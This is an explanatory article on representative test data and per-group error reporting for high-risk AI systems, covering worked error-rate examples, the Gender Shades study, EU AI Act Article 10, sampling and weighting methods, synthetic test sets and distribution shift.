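# Representative test data and per-group performance reporting for high-risk AI systems

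## What representative test data and per-group results are for

Representative test data are test cases that let a tester work out how an AI system will perform on the people and under the conditions it will be used for. Per-group reporting gives the system's error rates for each group of people, such as older and younger patients, alongside the overall figure. Researchers call the underlying measurement disaggregated evaluation. Both matter most in medicine, hiring, welfare, credit and policing, where a wrong output can leave somebody without a diagnosis or a job.

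The tester runs the system on a test set of cases with known correct answers and counts the mistakes. Developers keep these cases out of the training data because a system can do well on training cases by having memorised them. The European Union's AI Act, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 10*, similarly defines testing data as data for "an independent evaluation" that confirms the system's expected performance before it goes on the market.

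The provider, the organisation that develops and sells the system, usually runs the test, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, relies on the result. The deployer wants to know how the system will perform on its own target population, meaning all the people or cases to which it will apply the system in a stated place and period. It also wants to know how the system will perform under its own deployment conditions: the equipment, site, language, workflow, staff, and decision threshold (the score above which the system raises a flag). A test on other people or other equipment may not predict that performance well. According to AESIA's *Data and data governance guideline* (2025), a non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, a developer who collects data from a single source may get good results on that source but a totally different accuracy on data from a new one.

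### The basic measures

For example, a clinic might try a screening tool on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The base rate, the share of patients who have the disease, is 10%. The tool misses 20 of the 100 sick patients, a false negative rate of 20%. It wrongly flags 45 of the 900 healthy patients, a false positive rate of 5%. Its 65 mistakes in 1,000 cases give an overall error rate of 6.5%. The overall rate combines two different harms, since a missed patient goes untreated while a wrongly flagged one undergoes a needless follow-up.

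Many systems produce a probability rather than a yes or no. For these systems, testers also check calibration, which is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the tool assigns a 30% risk to 300 patients and about 90 of them turn out to be ill, it is well calibrated at that level. It may still be badly calibrated for groups within the 300. Suppose 40 of 200 men and 50 of 100 women are ill. The true risk is then 20% for the men and 50% for the women, and a doctor who treats all 300 patients alike will undertreat the women.

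### Why an average does not travel

The same thing happens with error rates. Imagine a test set of 10,000 cases, with 9,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B.

| Group | Test cases | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 360 | 4% |
| B | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| All | 10,000 | 560 | 5.6% |

Suppose a deployer is considering buying the system for a site where B makes up 40% of cases. The deployer can use the per-group figures to forecast the error rate there. The 60% of cases with a 4% error rate contribute 2.4 percentage points, and the 40% with a 20% error rate contribute 8, so the expected error rate is 10.4%. Although the system is the same, this is nearly double the error rate on the test set.

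A deployer cannot make this forecast from the average alone, even if it knows exactly how many people from each group it serves. The overall error rate of 5.6% on this test set could come from a system that errs on 5.6% of both groups, which would also err on 5.6% of cases at the new site. If the system instead never errs on A and errs on 56% of B, it would be wrong 22.4% of the time at the new site. If all the errors fall on A, the new site would see an error rate of about 3.7%. The average therefore tells the deployer only that its own error rate will lie between 3.7% and 22.4%, a range too wide to be much use for a purchasing decision.

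*Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) gives an extreme example. Of 100 test cases, 90 come from group A and 10 from group B. The system is right about every case from A and wrong about every case from B, so its overall accuracy is 90% even though it is useless for B.

The 10.4% forecast assumes that each group's error rate will be the same at the new site as in the test. It may not be, because the members of B at the new site may be older or the cameras may be worse. The base rate, meaning the share of B that has the condition, may also differ. Suppose a quarter of B had the condition in the test, and B's 20% error rate came from a false negative rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 10% (a quarter of 50% plus three quarters of 10% makes 20%). If half of B has the condition at the new site, B's error rate rises to 30% even though the false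 negative and false positive rates haven't changed, and the overall forecast rises from 10.4% to 14.4%. A deployer who knew both rates and the local base rate could have made this correction, which is one reason to report false positives and false negatives separately. Calculation can't correct for the other differences, so somebody has to test under conditions like those at the new site.

### *Gender Shades* and what followed

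Per-group evaluation is older than the current debate about AI. The US Food and Drug Administration requires drug developers to report clinical trial results by race, gender and age, and researchers have tested face recognition by group since the early 2000s, as Barocas and colleagues recount. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) later made the practice widely known. It tested three commercial systems, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a face in a photograph as female or male.

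"Gender Shades" examined two existing test sets of faces, IJB-A and Adience. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A and 86.2% of Adience, while darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4%. The study therefore built its own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and labelled each face by gender and by skin type on a six-point scale that dermatologists use. On this set, the three gender classification systems it tested had overall accuracies between 87.9% and 93.7%. Their error rates were between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

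Reporting results by gender alone or by skin type alone would have understated the gap. IBM's system, for example, erred on 20.3% of all women and 22.4% of all darker-skinned people, but on 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Researchers call a group defined by a combination of attributes an intersectional group.

The IBM figures also make a real instance of the two-group arithmetic.

| Group | Share of the parliamentary set | Share of IJB-A | IBM error rate |
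|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 4.4% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 20.2% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 59.4% | 0.3% |

With the mix of the parliamentary set, these four rates combine to the 12.1% overall error that Buolamwini and Gebru report. With the mix of IJB-A they combine to about 5.1%. The same classifier, with the same failure on one darker-skinned woman in three, would have looked more than twice as good. (The second figure assumes that the rates carry over to IJB-A's less orderly photographs, which is probably generous to IBM. The portraits have steady light and a fixed pose, and Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on harder images.)

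Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the analysis on the 437 South African portraits alone, because differences in quality between the African and European portraits might have caused the errors. The South African portraits have consistent light and pose and include both lighter and darker faces. The pattern held, with error rates for darker-skinned women between 23.8% and 36.0%. This seems to be good evidence that photo quality doesn't explain the pattern, though some of the comparison groups were tiny. Only about 27 of the South African portraits show lighter-skinned women, and zero errors in 27 cases is compatible with a true error rate of around 10%. The study also doesn't establish the cause, though Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go together with facial shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data.

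The practice spread quickly afterwards. According to Barocas and colleagues, follow-up work found that the three companies had acted on the disparities. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had tested commercial face recognition for decades, published its first breakdown of false positives and false negatives by race, sex, age and country of birth. Stanford researchers tested speech recognition systems from five large companies and found that they misheard far more words from Black speakers than from white ones. Barocas and colleagues regard most of the well-known studies as exploratory, because they are good at finding disparities but less good at establishing that group membership, rather than something correlated with it, caused them.

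### What "high-risk" means, and what Article 10 requires

In ordinary usage, a high-risk system is one whose errors can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The AI Act makes this a legal category, and the European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways a system can fall into it. The first covers systems that are products under the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or safety components of such products, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example. The second covers uses in eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Software that sorts CVs or scores credit applicants belongs to this second group.

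A system in one of those eight areas is not high-risk if it only performs a narrow procedural task, or improves work that a person has already completed, and poses no significant risk of harm. However, a system that profiles people is always high-risk if its use is on the list.

Article 10 sets standards for the training, validation and testing data of high-risk systems. Paragraph 3, in the consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires data that are, in view of the system's intended purpose, relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the people or groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used. Under paragraph 4, data sets must take into account the particular features of the geographical, contextual, behavioural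 or functional setting of use, to the extent that the intended purpose requires it. In the terms introduced above, paragraph 3 mainly concerns the target population and paragraph 4 the deployment conditions.

The standard also applies to labels, the answers recorded as correct, which testers use to count a system's mistakes. Recital 67 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) expressly mentions them. Accurate labels are especially important for per-group results. If the labels come from clinicians who missed a disease more often in women, a system that repeats their mistakes will look accurate for women.

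Paragraph 6 covers systems that involve no training, such as a benefits calculator whose rules experts wrote by hand. These systems have no training data, but the same requirements apply to their test data. This is sensible because hand-written rules, like trained models, can work for one population but not for another.

Article 10 gives no number for "sufficiently", and it covers the data rather than the results. Articles 4a and 13 fill part of the gap. Article 4a lets providers process data such as ethnicity under strict conditions to detect bias, and Article 13 covers the information that deployers must receive. Technical standards should eventually supply the detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

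The missing standards are also a reason none of these duties applies yet. The duties were to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). An amending regulation of 8 July 2026 moved that date to 2 December 2027 and set 2 August 2028 for systems under the product route (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For some products, including machinery, the amended Act leaves the requirements to the sector's own safety law, and Article 10 does not apply to them directly.

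### A mirror of the population, or enough of each group

"Representative" suggests a test set that contains each group in the same proportion as the target population. Such a set gives the overall error rate directly, but it may include too few people from a small group to measure that group's error rate precisely. If B were 1% of the population rather than 10%, a proportional test set of 10,000 cases would contain 100 people from B. With 20 errors among them, the 95% confidence interval for B's error rate (a range computed so that, over repeated samples, it contains the true value 95% of the time) would run from roughly 12% to 28%.

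The alternative is a test set with enough cases from every group, like the one in *Gender Shades*. The plain average over such a set can misstate the overall error rate. If the tester in the worked example takes 5,000 cases from each group, the average is 12%, which is not the error rate at any site in the example. A tester who knows the true shares can correct this by weighting the groups at 90% and 10%, which gives 5.6% again. The set also measures B's error rate more precisely than a representative set of the same size, because it includes more cases from B.

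| 10,000 test cases | Margin of error, group B | Margin of error, overall |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror (9,000 A, 1,000 B) | ±2.5 points | ±0.45 points |
| Balanced (5,000 A, 5,000 B) | ±1.1 points | ±0.5 points |

The margin of error for B falls by more than half, while the overall estimate, after weighting, becomes only slightly less precise. This is why testers often oversample small groups, drawing a larger share of the test cases from them than their share of the population.

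Weighting corrects only the proportions between groups, so it works only if the cases from B are a fair sample of B. The darker-skinned women in *Gender Shades* were members of parliament, nearly all in Africa, who had sat for official portraits. No weighting of their results would show how well a system performs on women who walk past a shop's security camera. Barocas and colleagues use a similar example, a system that counts customers from a wall-mounted camera. The shop would learn little about that system from a test on well-lit, front-facing portraits, however well balanced the portraits were.

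The two aims can also call for conflicting test conditions. To establish that a system treats two groups differently, a tester would like to hold everything else equal, including light, pose and image age, though these often vary in use. NIST found more false negatives for Asian faces than for Black or white ones, but notes that the gap may come from differences between the groups in the time elapsed between the two photographs being compared. Holding such factors fixed removes this doubt but can hide real differences. Poor light harms face detection more for darker skin, and a test in good light only would miss that. A deployer who needs to forecast performance in use should therefore want poor light in the test set.

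One test set might therefore not serve both purposes. Article 10(3) allows a provider to meet the requirements with a combination of data sets, such as a sample that mirrors the deployment plus extra cases from groups too small to measure in that sample.

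## Describing the deployment and drawing a test sample from it

A proportional test set and one with extra cases from small groups both start from a written description of the deployment, because without it nobody can tell whether a case belongs in the test.

### Writing down the deployment

Take a provider that wants to sell a tool to a region's 40 hospitals. The tool reads chest X-rays and moves suspected pneumonia to the top of the radiologist's queue. Its description might look like this.

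| Item | Entry | Consequence for the test |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Reordering the queue of adult chest X-rays | X-rays that only check a feeding tube count too, since they join the same queue |
| Sites | All 40 hospitals, 12 of them rural | Images from the two teaching hospitals are not enough |
| Period | January to December 2027 | Cases must cover winter and summer |
| Equipment | Fixed and portable machines of five makes | Portable machines need cases of their own |
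| Users | Radiologists by day, emergency doctors at night | The test must include night-time images |
| Exclusions | Patients under 16 | No children's images |

The period lies in the future, so the tester has to sample from the recent past and assume that next year will resemble it.

Exclusions need the most care, because they can hide failures. If the tool rejects blurred images and the test leaves them out, the test will underrepresent patients too ill to leave their beds, because hospitals image them with portable machines, which produce more blur. A similar problem affects face identification, which works only on faces that another program has already detected. Barocas and colleagues point out that a test on images where detection succeeded leaves out everyone whose face the detector missed. They add that NIST therefore recommends reporting disparities for every component of such a system.

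The entry for users matters because a laboratory test on stored images leaves out the people who act on the output. An emergency doctor on a night shift may trust the tool more than a radiologist would. If the provider claims that the tool gets patients treated sooner, only a test in the hospital can check that claim.

The AI Act requires much of this to be documented. Article 10(2) covers the origin of the data, the assumptions about what they measure and represent, and any gaps that would prevent compliance, according to *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, slides by the convenor of the European working group drafting the data standard (Davenport, 2025).

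### Finding a list or stream to draw from

A sampling frame is the list or stream from which the tester draws cases. For the X-ray tool, it could be the hospitals' shared image archive. The frame rarely matches the target population exactly. Three rural hospitals may keep a separate archive, so their patients have no chance of selection, and no later calculation can make up for their absence. The shared archive may also hold children's images, which the tester should remove. A patient in intensive care who has an X-ray every morning for two weeks appears 14 times, so the tester must decide whether the results are about images or patients.

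A simple check is to count the frame by hospital, month, age, sex and machine, and compare the counts with the hospitals' own activity figures. If 15% of the hospitals' chest X-rays come from patients over 80 but only 6% of those in the archive do, the archive is missing some of these patients' X-rays.

Test cases need correct answers, which makes it tempting to use only the cases that already have one. A frame of X-rays that a CT scan later confirmed would be convenient, but doctors order CT scans mostly for puzzling or serious cases. The same happens with chatbots and other deployed systems, where a human often reviews a conversation because of a complaint or an automatic flag. Such a process usually gives no known chance of selection, according to Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. The safer order is to draw from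 the whole archive first and then pay radiologists to establish the answers for the cases drawn. (Their answers may be wrong too, a separate problem.)

Where no list exists, the tester can sample from the stream, for example by taking every 300th X-ray after a random start. The image-sharing company Pinterest monitors its content with a daily random sample.

### Three ways to draw the sample

In a simple random sample, every possible set of 3,000 cases is equally likely to be drawn. If the 40 hospitals take a million chest X-rays a year, each image has a 0.3% chance of selection. The method needs no information about the cases, but the number drawn from each group varies by chance.

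In stratified sampling, the tester splits the sampling frame into strata, such as patient groups or types of machine, and draws a random sample from each. This lets the tester fix the number of cases per stratum instead of leaving it to chance, and sample some strata more heavily. However, the frame must already record the relevant attribute, and many hospital archives don't record ethnicity or disability.

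In cluster sampling, the tester picks some hospitals at random and draws images only from those, which saves on travel and contracts. The resulting estimates are less precise because errors within one hospital tend to resemble each other. A badly adjusted machine, for example, affects all the images it takes. By the usual approximation, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per hospital and ρ measures how alike the errors within a hospital are. With ρ at only 0.02, 3,000 images from 10 hospitals give the same precision as about 430 independent images, while 3,000 images from 30 hospitals give the same precision as about 1,000. Adding hospitals is therefore usually better than taking more images from each. Several images of one patient also form a cluster.

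All three methods give probability samples, in which every case in the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection. Asking an expert to pick "typical" cases or calling for volunteers doesn't give a probability sample. More elaborate selection methods don't clearly outperform random selection. Developers of language models often save money by testing on part of a benchmark, chosen by hand or by computer, and predicting the full score from it. Kawano and colleagues cite a comparison in which none of these methods consistently beat the plain average over a random subset when the model under test was more accurate than the models used to make the prediction.

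### Weighting each case by its chance of selection

Weighting groups by their true shares, as in the earlier two-group example, is a special case of a more general method, which divides each result by the case's chance of selection:

estimated error rate = (1/N) × sum over the sampled cases of (y / π)

Here N is the number of cases in the frame, y is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and π is the case's chance of selection. A case with a 1-in-900 chance of selection gets a weight of 900. It appears in about one of every 900 samples and counts 900 times when it does, so on average it counts once. The same is true of every case, so this estimate, called the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, is right on average under any sampling design.

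Suppose the million X-rays come from three patient groups that make up 90%, 8% and 2% of the total, and that the tool's true error rates are 4%, 10% and 20%. The overall error rate is then 4.8%. A simple random sample of 3,000 will contain about 2,700, 240 and 60 cases from the three groups, so the estimated error rate for the smallest group will have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way.

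Equal allocation takes 1,000 cases from each group instead.

| Group | X-rays in frame | Sampled | Chance of selection | Weight | Errors found | Errors after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 900 | 900 | 40 | 36,000 |
| B | 80,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 80 | 80 | 100 | 8,000 |
| C | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 20 | 200 | 4,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | | | 340 | 48,000 |

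The raw error rate in this sample is 340 in 3,000, or 11.3%, more than twice the true rate of 4.8%. The weighted errors come to 48,000 in a million, which matches the true rate.

The overall figure is less precise than before, because it now depends mainly on the 1,000 cases from group A. If the errors have the same variance σ² in every group, the variance of the weighted estimate is

(0.90² + 0.08² + 0.02²) × σ²/1,000 = 0.8168 × σ²/1,000

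A proportional sample of 3,000 has a variance of σ²/3,000. The variance under equal allocation is 3 × 0.8168, or about 2.45, times as large. The overall figure from 3,000 equally allocated cases is therefore only as precise as one from about 1,220 proportional cases, and its confidence interval is 57% wider than with 3,000 proportional cases. With the error rates in the example, the ratio falls to about 2.1, because group A has the lowest error rate and therefore the least variable results.

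A tester can also compromise between the two extremes. The table gives 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the same three groups.

| Cases from A / B / C | A | B | C | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,700 / 240 / 60 | ±0.7 | ±3.8 | ±10.1 | ±0.8 |
| 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 | ±1.2 | ±1.9 | ±2.5 | ±1.1 |
| 2,000 / 500 / 500 | ±0.9 | ±2.6 | ±3.5 | ±0.8 |

The compromise in the last row seems the best of the three for most purposes, because it cuts the margin for the smallest group by two thirds while barely widening the overall margin.

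Weights can also differ within a group. If the tester picks 10 of the 40 hospitals at random and then 300 images at random from each, an image in a hospital that takes 25,000 X-rays a year has a 10/40 × 300/25,000, or 0.3%, chance of being drawn. In a hospital that takes twice as many X-rays, each image has half that chance and needs twice the weight. A tester who doesn't record these chances while drawing the sample may not be able to reconstruct them later.

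### What happens when selection is biased: the PRISM conversations

Kawano and colleagues show what goes wrong when a tester ignores unequal chances of selection. They used PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models in which participants rated every response from 1 to 100. They split its 68,371 ratings into 63 domains, one for each combination of 21 models and three conversation types. Because every response has a rating, the true average in each domain is known.

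At each step, participants saw several responses and chose one to continue with. They rated the chosen responses 81.7 on average and the rejected ones 54.1. To imitate a review process that mostly covers unhappy users, the study drew samples in which a chosen response was 0.54 times as likely to be included as a rejected one. It then computed averages and intervals as if all responses had been equally likely to be drawn. It repeated this 100 times at each of several sample sizes.

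The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. More data narrows the interval around the wrong value, an effect that the statistician Xiao-Li Meng summed up as "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." For example, if participants had chosen 40% of all responses, the true average would be 65.1. But chosen responses would make up only about 26% of the biased sample, so its average would be 61.4. This gap doesn't depend on the number of ratings.

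In a separate experiment on the same dataset, Kawano and colleagues drew ratings at random within each domain. The typical error of a domain average was 2.5 points with 10% of the ratings and 1.7 points with 20%. The intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time in both cases.

The bias in the demonstration was not extreme. At the 5% sample size, the correlation between a response's rating and its being in the sample was only about 0.03, and the resulting bias was similar to that of a typical online opt-in survey. A tester would probably not notice it from the sample alone. The tester could have another language model predict all the ratings and use the sample only to correct its predictions, but this would not help much. The study's judge model scored chosen and rejected responses only about 5 points apart, while the participants put them about 28 points apart, so the corrections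 would also be biased.

In this demonstration, the problem would have been easy to correct because the researchers had set the selection probabilities themselves and could have weighted by them. With real complaints and flags, nobody knows these probabilities, so the tester has to model them, which is much less reliable.

### Keeping test cases apart from training data

A random test sample can still overstate performance if the system was trained on data from the same people, which happens easily in medical imaging. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2026) used 168,694 slices from the chest CT scans of only 1,718 patients, an average of nearly 100 slices each, and divided the data by patient. If the slices had been divided at random, almost every test patient would also have had slices in the training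 data, and a classifier could have scored well by recognising the patient.

Separation by site matters when the provider will sell to places it has no data from. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026) tested chest X-ray classifiers on MIMIC-CXR, the dataset that supplied their training images, and on CheXpert, which comes from a different hospital. They set the threshold on each dataset so that the classifiers flagged 10% of the images without a collapsed lung. Their better set of classifiers missed about 29% of collapsed lungs on new images from MIMIC-CXR and about 57% on CheXpert. Differences in patients or labelling may explain part of the gap, but a provider that tested only on MIMIC-CXR would not have detected it.

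The deployment description determines whether to hold out whole hospitals. If the tool will run only in the 40 hospitals that supplied its training data, the test should use new patients from those hospitals. If the provider also plans to sell it elsewhere, some hospitals should contribute no training data.

The test cases should also be more recent than the training cases, because the deployed system will handle cases that come after its training data. A random split across five years lets the system learn from 2026 cases to predict 2024 cases, which no deployed system can do. As of June 2025, the draft European data standard had a section on the "semantic independence" of testing data, according to Davenport. The term suggests that removing exact duplicates won't be enough.

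### Routine records and prospective collection

So far the cases have come from an archive. Such routine records have the great advantage of coming from the real patients, machines and staff, and often from a frame that supports a probability sample. They can be available even before deployment. Barocas and colleagues mention a test of models for a child-welfare hotline that used records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which was considering the models.

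Records are weaker on small groups and on labels. They cover only people who reached the service, so an archive can't represent patients who never got an X-ray. They may not include group membership, and asking people years later is seldom practical. They also reflect old equipment and habits. If someone else gathered the data for another purpose, an undocumented cleaning step may have removed the difficult cases.

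Prospective collection means gathering new cases for the test. The provider could run the X-ray tool for some months with its output hidden from staff, and have radiologists read a random sample of the images. The sample would include images from current machines and night shifts, and the tester can ask patients about their ethnicity or disability. To see how staff respond to the output, the provider would need to run a pilot in which staff use it.

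Collecting test data from participants is slow and expensive, especially for rare groups, and it misses anyone who doesn't take part. Barocas and colleagues cite a study in which many people with disabilities couldn't record and upload the video or speech samples that would have improved systems for people like them. It also puts the burden of taking part on groups that are often already disadvantaged.

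### Purpose-built sets: Sony's FHIBE

Some developers build a test set from scratch with people who have agreed to appear in it. A thorough recent example is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) from Sony's AI division, which contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, *Nature*). The subjects gave informed consent, earned a median of 12 times the local minimum wage, and can withdraw their images at any time. They reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess these from a photograph.

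This detail makes FHIBE useful for explaining failures. One face detector did worse on people who use "he" pronouns than on people who use "she" pronouns. The annotations made it possible to trace part of the gap to baldness, which suggests a different fix from collecting more pictures of men.

FHIBE can't be used to estimate how often a system will fail in a particular deployment. About 45% of its images come from Africa and 41% from Asia and Oceania, but only 4.4%, or roughly 450 images, come from Europe. This balance was deliberate, since other image sets underrepresent Africa, but it doesn't match the people at any shop or border crossing in Europe. Weighting by region could correct the regional proportions, but not the selection of participants within each region. Participants were adults who worked through crowdsourcing companies and had passed a short English test, and nobody knows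 how likely any given person was to be included.

FHIBE's pictures are also easier than those many systems will have to process. People usually stand close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, and on many tasks models scored better on FHIBE than on sets of web images. Such differences can even reverse a finding about groups. Person detectors were more accurate for darker-skinned people on FHIBE, but for lighter-skinned people on another fairness benchmark, FACET. When Xiang and colleagues looked only at FHIBE images in which most of the body was visible, one detector showed no significant difference by skin tone. Much of the apparent effect of skin tone therefore seems to have come from how people were posed or hidden.

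Size is another limit. Dividing the images by age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone together gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. The team spent nearly $308,500 collecting 28,703 images and about $450,000 more on quality checks, legal work and a data platform. That comes to around $74 for each published image, not counting the salaries of the project's 25 researchers, engineers and managers.

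Fair pay may have attracted fraud. The team removed 3,848 images because the people who submitted them might not have been the people pictured. These images more often showed older and lighter-skinned people, possibly because the companies paid more for groups that were hard to recruit. Removing them changed the dataset's demographic mix.

### Synthetic test cases

Synthetic data appear to offer a way around these problems. A generative model trained on real records can produce as many new cases as the tester asks for, such as 1,000 chest X-rays of Asian women over 80. Real data are almost unobtainable for some combinations of patient characteristics. *Scorecard for synthetic medical data evaluation* (Zamzmi, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, gives the example of skin cancer in Black patients and proposes seven criteria for judging synthetic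 medical data.

The best evidence in favour of synthetic test sets comes from three studies by one group in Maastricht. Each measured a classifier's performance for each demographic group on a large real reference set, then compared how closely a small real test set and a large synthetic one matched those results. The earliest, *Enabling Granular Subgroup Level Model Evaluations by Generating Synthetic Medical Time Series* (Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues, 2025), used intensive-care records and 32 groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. Synthetic patients from the best generator gave the closer match in 72% to 84% of groups, depending on the task. Those from two weaker generators did so in 44% to 72%.

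These numbers are probably too favorable. In the intensive-care study, the generator had trained on the same patients who made up the reference set. In the CT study, it had trained on most of the images from which the reference set was drawn. A tester with only a small sample of a group would not have enough data to train such a generator.

The X-ray study is more convincing because its reference set was separate from all training data. It measured performance by AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a random image with a disease above a random image without it. Of the 27 groups it compared, the nine rarest had 6 to 47 images each in the small real test set. For these groups, AUROC estimates from real images differed from the reference value by 0.074 on average, and estimates from synthetic images by 0.023. For the nine most common groups, real images gave the more accurate estimates,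 with an error of 0.010 compared with 0.038 for synthetic images. The CT study found a similar pattern, with real images becoming more accurate than synthetic ones at around 1,500 real slices per group.

For Asian women aged 60 to 80, the classifier's AUROC was 0.878 on the 51 real test images and 0.777 on the synthetic images, compared with a reference value of 0.783. A hospital that relied on the small real sample would have thought the classifier much better for these women than it was.

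However, AUROC measures only ranking, and patients are harmed by missed diagnoses at a fixed threshold. The synthetic X-rays were much less accurate for estimating how often the classifier called a diseased image healthy. Even with all groups pooled, the estimate was off by 9.7 percentage points, and with two rival generators it was off by 23.5 and 28.4 points. The study tested only one classifier, and Ibrahim and colleagues write that real cohorts remain necessary for final validation.

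It isn't always clear that the synthetic patients belong to the group requested, either. A separate program identified the age band of the synthetic CT slices correctly about a third of the time, while guessing would be right one time in five. The program may be inaccurate, but a tester should hesitate to report results for "over-80s" on such images.

The deeper objection is that a generator has no information about what its source data don't contain. Baggio (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Generated Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, argues that synthetic data for neglected groups are approximations based on other people, and can look fairer than the original data while misrepresenting those groups. This is an argument rather than an experiment, and the X-ray study partly answers it. That study withheld 16 demographic groups from training, and two radiologists rated the realism of synthetic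 images of those groups at 4.2 out of 5, against 4.9 for real images. But a realistic image may still show the wrong pattern of disease. If poorer patients arrive at hospital sicker, and the source data contain few of them, the synthetic images may not reflect that difference.

Evidence on simulated people is less encouraging. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared human users in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria with language models that simulated users in customer-service tasks. The models were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, the kind of groups for which a tester would most want substitutes. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* warns that simulated patients may also present too many textbook cases and too few incomplete or culturally varied descriptions of symptoms.

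Synthetic data can also make a tester overconfident. In the X-ray study, the rarest groups had between 26 and 48 patients in the training data. If a generator turns them into 10,000 images, the usual formula will give a very narrow confidence interval, but the images still contain information about only a few dozen people, plus whatever the generator learned from other groups. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) reports that, for this reason, analysts who treat synthetic data as real get biased results and badly miscalibrated intervals.

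Regulators have not agreed on when synthetic patients are acceptable for evaluating medical products, according to *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*, and as of 2025 findings from synthetic patients still needed confirmation on real data. That seems right given the evidence. A provider can reasonably use synthetic cases to find groups for which its system may be failing, and then spend its budget on real cases from those groups. It shouldn't report the error rate on synthetic cases as the system's error rate for those groups.

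## Detecting and correcting differences between test data and deployment

Even a well-drawn test sample comes from one time and place, while the system will be used in another. Next year's patients may differ from last year's, and a hospital that buys the X-ray tool later may serve a different population. Researchers call this distribution shift. Whether a tester can correct for it depends on what has changed.

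### What can change

Write x for the inputs the system receives, such as an image or a set of blood results, and y for the true outcome.

In covariate shift, the mix of cases, p(x), changes but the relation between inputs and outcome, p(y | x), stays the same. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives the example of a blood glucose monitor developed on obese younger men and then used by non-obese older men. Diabetes may be equally common in both groups, but the inputs differ greatly, so accuracy in the younger men is a poor guide to accuracy in the older men.

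In label shift, the base rate changes, but sick patients still resemble the sick patients in the test data, and healthy patients still resemble the healthy ones. The clinic's screening tool in the earlier example flagged 80 sick and 45 healthy people, so 64% of its flags were correct. In a clinic where only 2% of 1,000 patients are ill, the same error rates would give 16 correct flags and 49 wrong ones, so 25% of the flags would be correct.

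In concept drift, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, so the same input can later have a different correct answer. *Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening, diagnosis, precise treatment* mentions a patchy "ground-glass" pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards.

Real changes usually combine these. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* considers moving a model from a general hospital in Boston to a specialist heart centre. Patients there may have higher readings on a blood test for heart strain, and the rate of deterioration may differ. Staff may also intervene earlier, so fewer patients with the same readings get worse.

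### Detecting a shift

The simplest check is a table that compares the test data with recent deployment data, one variable at a time. A common measure is the standardised difference, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Analysts often treat a standardised difference of 0.1 or more as worth attention.

*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to predict death or hospital admission within 90 days. The study covered more than 5 million veterans a year and treated the top tenth of scores as high-risk. The share of high-risk veterans who died or entered hospital within 90 days fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% by 2020. Nineteen input variables shifted markedly, including office visits, hospital stays and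 blood pressure, mostly in the first year of the pandemic.

Retraining the model without those variables didn't reduce the deterioration, so checking the inputs alone would have identified the wrong cause. Most of the deterioration came from a fall in the base rate. Deaths and admissions fell from 3.8% to 3.0% of all veterans, while the score kept flagging a tenth of them. Even if the score had caught the same share of outcomes as in 2016, about 48%, only 14.4% of its flags would have been correct in 2020.

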